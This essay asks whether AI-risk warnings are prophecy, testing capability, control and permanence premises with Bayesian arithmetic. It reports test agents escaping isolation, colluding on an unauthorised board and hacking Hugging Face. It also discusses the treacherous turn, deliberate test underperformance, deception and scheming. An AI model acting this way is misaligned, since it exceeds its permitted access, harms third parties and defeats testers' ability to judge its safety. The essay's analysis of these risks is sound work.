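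Some people who warn about AI dislike the religious tone as much as Thelot does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people rose to the top of the debate, using language reminiscent of religion and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He also thinks the world was much closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

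In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei is attacking people who speak plainly so that he can occupy a sensible-looking middle ground. Amodei's own essay opens in language that would suit a sermon, calling the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". A critic who judged arguments by their tone would have to dismiss his essay too. His claims do differ from those of the people he criticises, since he thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

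### Three premises

The claim that AI makes this era decisive has three parts:

1. **Capability:** AI will soon match or exceed people at most intellectual work.
2. **Control:** such systems may escape human control.
3. **Permanence:** the outcome would be permanent.

An argument's resemblance to prophecy is some reason to doubt a premise, but only when people can't check the evidence for that premise themselves.

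#### Capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It gives them a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines each task's length as the time it takes a human expert. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

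A working year is about 50 working weeks, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes about 5.6 doublings. If the trend continued, models would reach year-long tasks in about 20 months, around July 2028. If doubling took twice as long, they would get there in the spring of 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index, and the best score on it also rose steadily, by about 14 points a year, over the two years to September 2026.

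These figures come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and coding but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as with choosing a direction for research.

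Ramez Naam makes a similar criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about how their staff use AI, he argues that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests. He also says that the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the best-known forecasts implied. If he is right, an extrapolation to July 2028 predicts only how models will perform on tests.

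METR has also studied whether AI is speeding up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. It warned that its index might exaggerate the improvement and that earlier progress might have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

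Hardly any outsiders can check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a critic who thought the report was "missing too much", and notes that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. Most readers must therefore rely on METR's honesty and competence, so questions about motive are fair here in a way they are not for the published task results.

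Surveys of experts give a wide range of dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, carried out in December 2024, in which the typical respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the surveyors asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 56-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

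In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which used a more demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. The median expert gave it an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. That implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

A cautious reader can therefore still doubt that AI will match people soon. But the dispute is about how well test results carry over to other work, and both sides can learn from each new set of results. The resemblance between Moravec's books and the Book of Revelation isn't evidence on that question.

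#### Control

Amodei rejects the view that a program trained to follow instructions could no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner could. His reason is that developers have already seen AI models deceive, blackmail, scheme and cheat, and show odder behaviour such as obsessions. He says training a model is more like growing something than building it.

The opposite view is that disaster is all but certain. Its proponents argue that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power and will eventually take it from people. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text. He makes the weaker claim that models develop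 strange behaviour for many reasons and that some of it will be persistent and destructive, which is dangerous in a capable enough system. He gives the example of a model that learns from science fiction to rebel.

Recent evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

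The incident shows that agents can get past limits their developers rely on, and can cooperate to do so, but not that they wanted power or wished anyone harm. METR's best explanation was that they were trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had also set them a hacking task, so their readiness to hack is less surprising than it would be in a translation program. People discovered what had happened and moved to contain the agents, so nobody lost control permanently.

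The incident's weight as evidence depends on how likely such an incident was if the control premise is false. Suppose a reader thinks that something like it was 90 per cent likely by now if advanced AI will eventually escape control, and 45 per cent likely if it won't, since careless testing could produce a break-in either way. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so if the reader had given the premise a 20 per cent chance, they should raise that to 33 per cent. This is a significant change, but it still leaves the reader very uncertain.

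So the control premise can be partly checked. People can study how present systems behave, but the premise is about much more capable systems, and inferring their behavior from that of present systems relies on argument.

#### Permanence

AI can make this era decisive for the whole future only if the outcome is permanent or close to it. Human extinction would be permanent. But people could lose power to an AI and survive, or one group could use an obedient AI to take control of everyone else. It is much harder to say whether either situation would last.

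The usual argument for permanence starts from Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The first superintelligent AI might become so much more powerful than its rivals that it could shape the future of all life that began on Earth. The Swedish mathematician Häggström explains why it might keep that position. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expect an AI to protect itself and prevent changes to its goal, by the same reasoning that leads people to expect it to seek power. A human dictator eventually dies and his successors may want something else, whereas an AI of this kind could copy itself and would have no such successors.

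Every step in this argument is informal. Häggström calls the theory of an AI's goals the "pretty much only game in town" for predicting what a superintelligent system would do, but he isn't fully convinced by it. If Amodei is right that models have many conflicting motives rather than one fixed goal, it's less clear what such a system would be preserving. Rival AIs might also keep one another in check, or a ruling AI might break down in ways nobody has thought of.

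No experiment can settle how long such a regime would last. Anyone persuaded by the argument for value lock-in is relying mainly on their own sense of plausibility, so a reader's tendency to be moved by apocalyptic stories still matters here. The idea of an order that never ends is also the part of the AI story that most resembles the kingdom in Geraci's ancient texts.

Expert opinion doesn't help much with this premise either. In the survey of 1,580 researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10 per cent, and a quarter of respondents put it at 25 per cent or more. The question combines all three premises, so we can't tell from the answers what respondents thought about permanence. The researchers who ran the survey warn that even experts may be inaccurate about something unprecedented.

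### A prophecy in Bedford

Geraci and Robinson describe an English prophecy that makes a good comparison. Joanna Southcott, who died in 1814, left a sealed box of prophetic writings. A century later, a widow named Mabel Barltrop, whose followers believed she was the daughter of God, founded the Panacea Society in Bedford. The society campaigned for the bishops of England to meet and open the box, which it thought contained the secrets of eternal peace. The bishops ignored the request, and the box remains shut. The society's last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus to return.

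Southcott claimed that her message came from God, a source nobody else could consult. The capability premise rests on tests that other researchers can run on the same models. Where Anthropic redacted evidence, however, the public has to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

*Mechanism.* Barltrop's followers did not explain how reading old papers would bring peace. Bostrom explains how an AI might cause a catastrophe, so critics can attack each step separately, as Amodei does with the claim that AI will seek power. Kurzweil's mechanism is less satisfactory. According to Geraci, Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns "demands exponential growth in orderly systems", including human culture, which comes close to calling the outcome destiny. A mechanism doesn't make a claim true, but it gives people something to test before the predicted date.

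Predictions about AI differ in how far they treat the outcome as fixed. Moravec and Kurzweil thought the transformation would come whatever people did. Amodei calls belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and says it would come later if companies or governments slowed development. Other predictions sound more fixed. Mother Jones quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo saying that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, "will be happening in 2027 after all".

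Making a prediction conditional does not by itself show good method, since Barltrop's was conditional too. Her prophecy depended on a meeting of bishops that never took place, so it was never tested. A warning of disaster "unless we stop" would also go untested if people did stop. The difference between the warning and the prophecy has to come from the mechanism, because evidence about a mechanism can accumulate while people argue about whether to stop.

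### Whether events could refute the warning

Some people who worry about AI have made predictions that events could soon contradict. Mother Jones reports that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. The magazine describes this prediction as an outlier even among people who fear AI.

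If May 2027 passes quietly, that will be only weak evidence against Christiano's view. Suppose he meant a 15 per cent chance, while a sceptic expects almost none. A quiet six months is 85 per cent likely on his view and nearly certain on the sceptic's, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.85. But if ten such independent forecasts all failed, the combined ratio would be about 0.2, which would reduce a probability of one half to roughly 1 in 6.

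Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to score because many of their deadlines have passed, but the scores depend on who chose the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the "loudest public predictions". By September, it had been able to settle five and had judged one correct. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code.

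Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results and reached nearly the opposite verdict. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat, and those who had been too optimistic were mainly company leaders. He suggests that what company leaders predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18. The two findings are compatible, because a site that collects loud claims by executives will find many that came true late or not at all. Todd had also predicted fast progress, so he has some interest in the result. Neither record resembles that of the preachers whose dates have all failed.

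These scorecards cover the capability premise only. Nobody has a record of correct or incorrect predictions about superintelligent AI escaping control.

#### Good behaviour read as concealment

The philosopher John Danaher raised a more serious doubt about whether evidence could ever count against the control premise. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compares Bostrom's reasoning with a defence of belief in God. He says he writes from sympathy and wants to repair the argument about AI, not ridicule it.

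The defence is a reply to the problem of evil. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. A good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The critics see no such good, so they infer that there probably isn't one, and therefore probably no God. *Sceptical theists* reject this inference. They say humans understand too little about what is good and how it comes about to tell whether suffering that seems pointless really is.

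Bostrom faced an objection of the same form. His critics proposed keeping a new AI in a closed environment, testing it repeatedly and releasing it only after it had shown itself to be safe. Bostrom replied that a hostile AI might take a *treacherous turn*. It would understand that people were testing it and behave well until it was too powerful to stop, then pursue its real goal. It might also deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it had become.

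In both cases the defender denies that we can infer how things are from how they seem, because a mind that people cannot fathom may be involved. Danaher thinks this reasoning has unwelcome consequences. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If he takes his own view seriously, he can't be confident that freeing her is right, because her suffering may serve a good beyond his understanding. Someone who takes the treacherous turn seriously should likewise distrust every AI that seems harmless. Danaher asks whether IBM's Watson, the program that won a television quiz, might already be acting harmless while it waits for a chance to turn on people.

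Danaher draws two opposing conclusions. One is that Bostrom's idea leads to absurd suspicions, so people should abandon or revise it and keep relying on careful tests, which have served them well. The other is that Bostrom is right but has not gone far enough, so people should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher notices a reason to favour the second. God is supposed to have made everything, so the whole world is evidence of what he is like, whereas an AI has made almost nothing and its testers see only what it does in their box.

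Häggström first thought the comparison was unfair, because theists say people are in this hopeless position now, while Bostrom was describing a possible future. He dropped the objection when he reached the passage about Watson, because if an AI could hide its intelligence, nobody could be certain that that future had not already arrived.

Bayes' rule shows how much of Danaher's charge is correct. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is hostile. Half of hostile models hide their hostility badly, and testers catch 90 per cent of these. The other half hide it perfectly and always pass, as do all safe models. If the new model passes, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 12 per cent. Even if tests caught every model that hides its hostility badly, a pass would lower the chance only to about 11 per cent, because no test of behaviour can catch a model that hides it perfectly.

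Passing a safety test does lower the chance of danger, however, and anyone who reads it as a sign of danger needs to explain why. That reading would be right only if hostile models were more likely to pass than safe ones, in which case failing would be reassuring. A person who becomes more worried whatever the result is reasoning badly. In METR's November results, models did poorly on tasks of judgement. A suspicious reader could make this mistake by saying that the models were deliberately underperforming, but a model trying to avoid alarm would have had as much reason to hold back on coding, where METR found rapid progress.

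The treacherous turn was a thought experiment in 2015, but developers have since seen behaviour that resembles parts of it. Amodei lists deception and scheming among the behaviours AI models have shown, and says misaligned behaviour has occurred during testing at Anthropic. He also says models are known to behave differently in different circumstances, so a fault might not show up in a test. METR also studied what OpenAI's agents wrote to one another before and during the attack on Hugging Face.

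This makes part of the claim checkable. Present models sometimes deceive people, and each known case is evidence both that models can deceive and that testers can catch at least some deception. Researchers can also measure how good the testers are. One team could train a model to hide a goal or a skill, and another team could try to find it without being told what it is. If testers found what was hidden in nine out of ten such models, a pass would reduce a 20 per cent chance of hostility to 2.4 per cent. Theists have no equivalent test, because nobody can check people's guesses about a god's intentions against a god whose intentions are known.

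But a model deliberately trained to hide something may be easier to expose than one that learned to on its own, and a more capable model may be harder to expose than either. The claim that some future system will evade every test still cannot be checked, and anyone who relies on it is in the position Danaher describes.

### A ledger for two readers

All the figures in this calculation are invented. It multiplies the probability that AI matches people at most intellectual work by 2050, the probability that it then escapes control, and the probability that the result is permanent if it does. The sceptical reader puts the first probability at 40 per cent, as the Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests, and the concerned reader puts it at 80 per cent.

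They begin with the same credences in the other two premises, based on how often past predictions of lost control and permanent change came true: about 3.4 per cent (odds of 1 to 28) for control and 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) for permanence. Both assign a likelihood ratio of 2 to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents, which raises their odds on control to 1 to 14.

They then read the informal arguments for each premise. The concerned reader finds them convincing, and believes she is convinced by 90 per cent of true arguments of this kind and 15 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 6. The sceptical reader is not convinced, and believes he rejects 40 per cent of true ones and 90 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 4/9.

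Suppose both now test themselves on old arguments about disasters with the names and dates removed. She finds that apocalyptic stories sway her too easily and that 30 per cent of the false ones convince her, so her ratio falls from 6 to 3. He finds that he dislikes such stories so much that he rejects 75 per cent of the true ones, so his ratio rises from 4/9 to 5/6.

| | Sceptical reader | Concerned reader | Sceptical reader after the test | Concerned reader after the test |
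|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability by 2050 | 40% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Loss of control, given capability | 3% | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| Permanence, given both | 10% | 60% | 17% | 43% |
| All three | 0.12% | 14% | 0.4% | 6% |

Before the test, the concerned reader's final figure is more than 100 times the sceptic's. The gap between the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project was of the same order. The capability premise accounts for only a factor of 2 in the readers' gap, and the rest comes from how they responded to arguments that neither could check.

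The record of past predictions makes the resemblance to prophecy relevant to the starting credences for control and permanence. The resemblance also affects how far readers should trust their own reactions to the arguments. It does not affect the capability row, and applying it again to the overall estimate would count that record twice.

A critic could go further and give the informal arguments no weight at all. Both readers would then give control a probability of about 7 per cent and permanence 20 per cent. The concerned reader's estimate of disaster would be about 1.1 per cent and the sceptic's 0.5 per cent. So even if the objection succeeded completely, she would still see a small chance of disaster, and his estimate would more than quadruple.

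The ledger leaves out other routes to a permanent outcome. Amodei also fears that a dictator or a company could use an obedient AI to seize power. If the concerned reader originally gave such a seizure a 10 per cent chance when AI stays under control, and a 30 per cent chance of being permanent if it happened, it would add 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 1.7 percentage points, to her 14 per cent.

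New measurements of capability would narrow the readers' disagreement less than the attention given to such measurements might suggest. If METR's next results convinced the sceptic that AI was certain to match people at most intellectual work by 2050, and he changed nothing else, his original figure would rise from 0.12 to 0.3 per cent.
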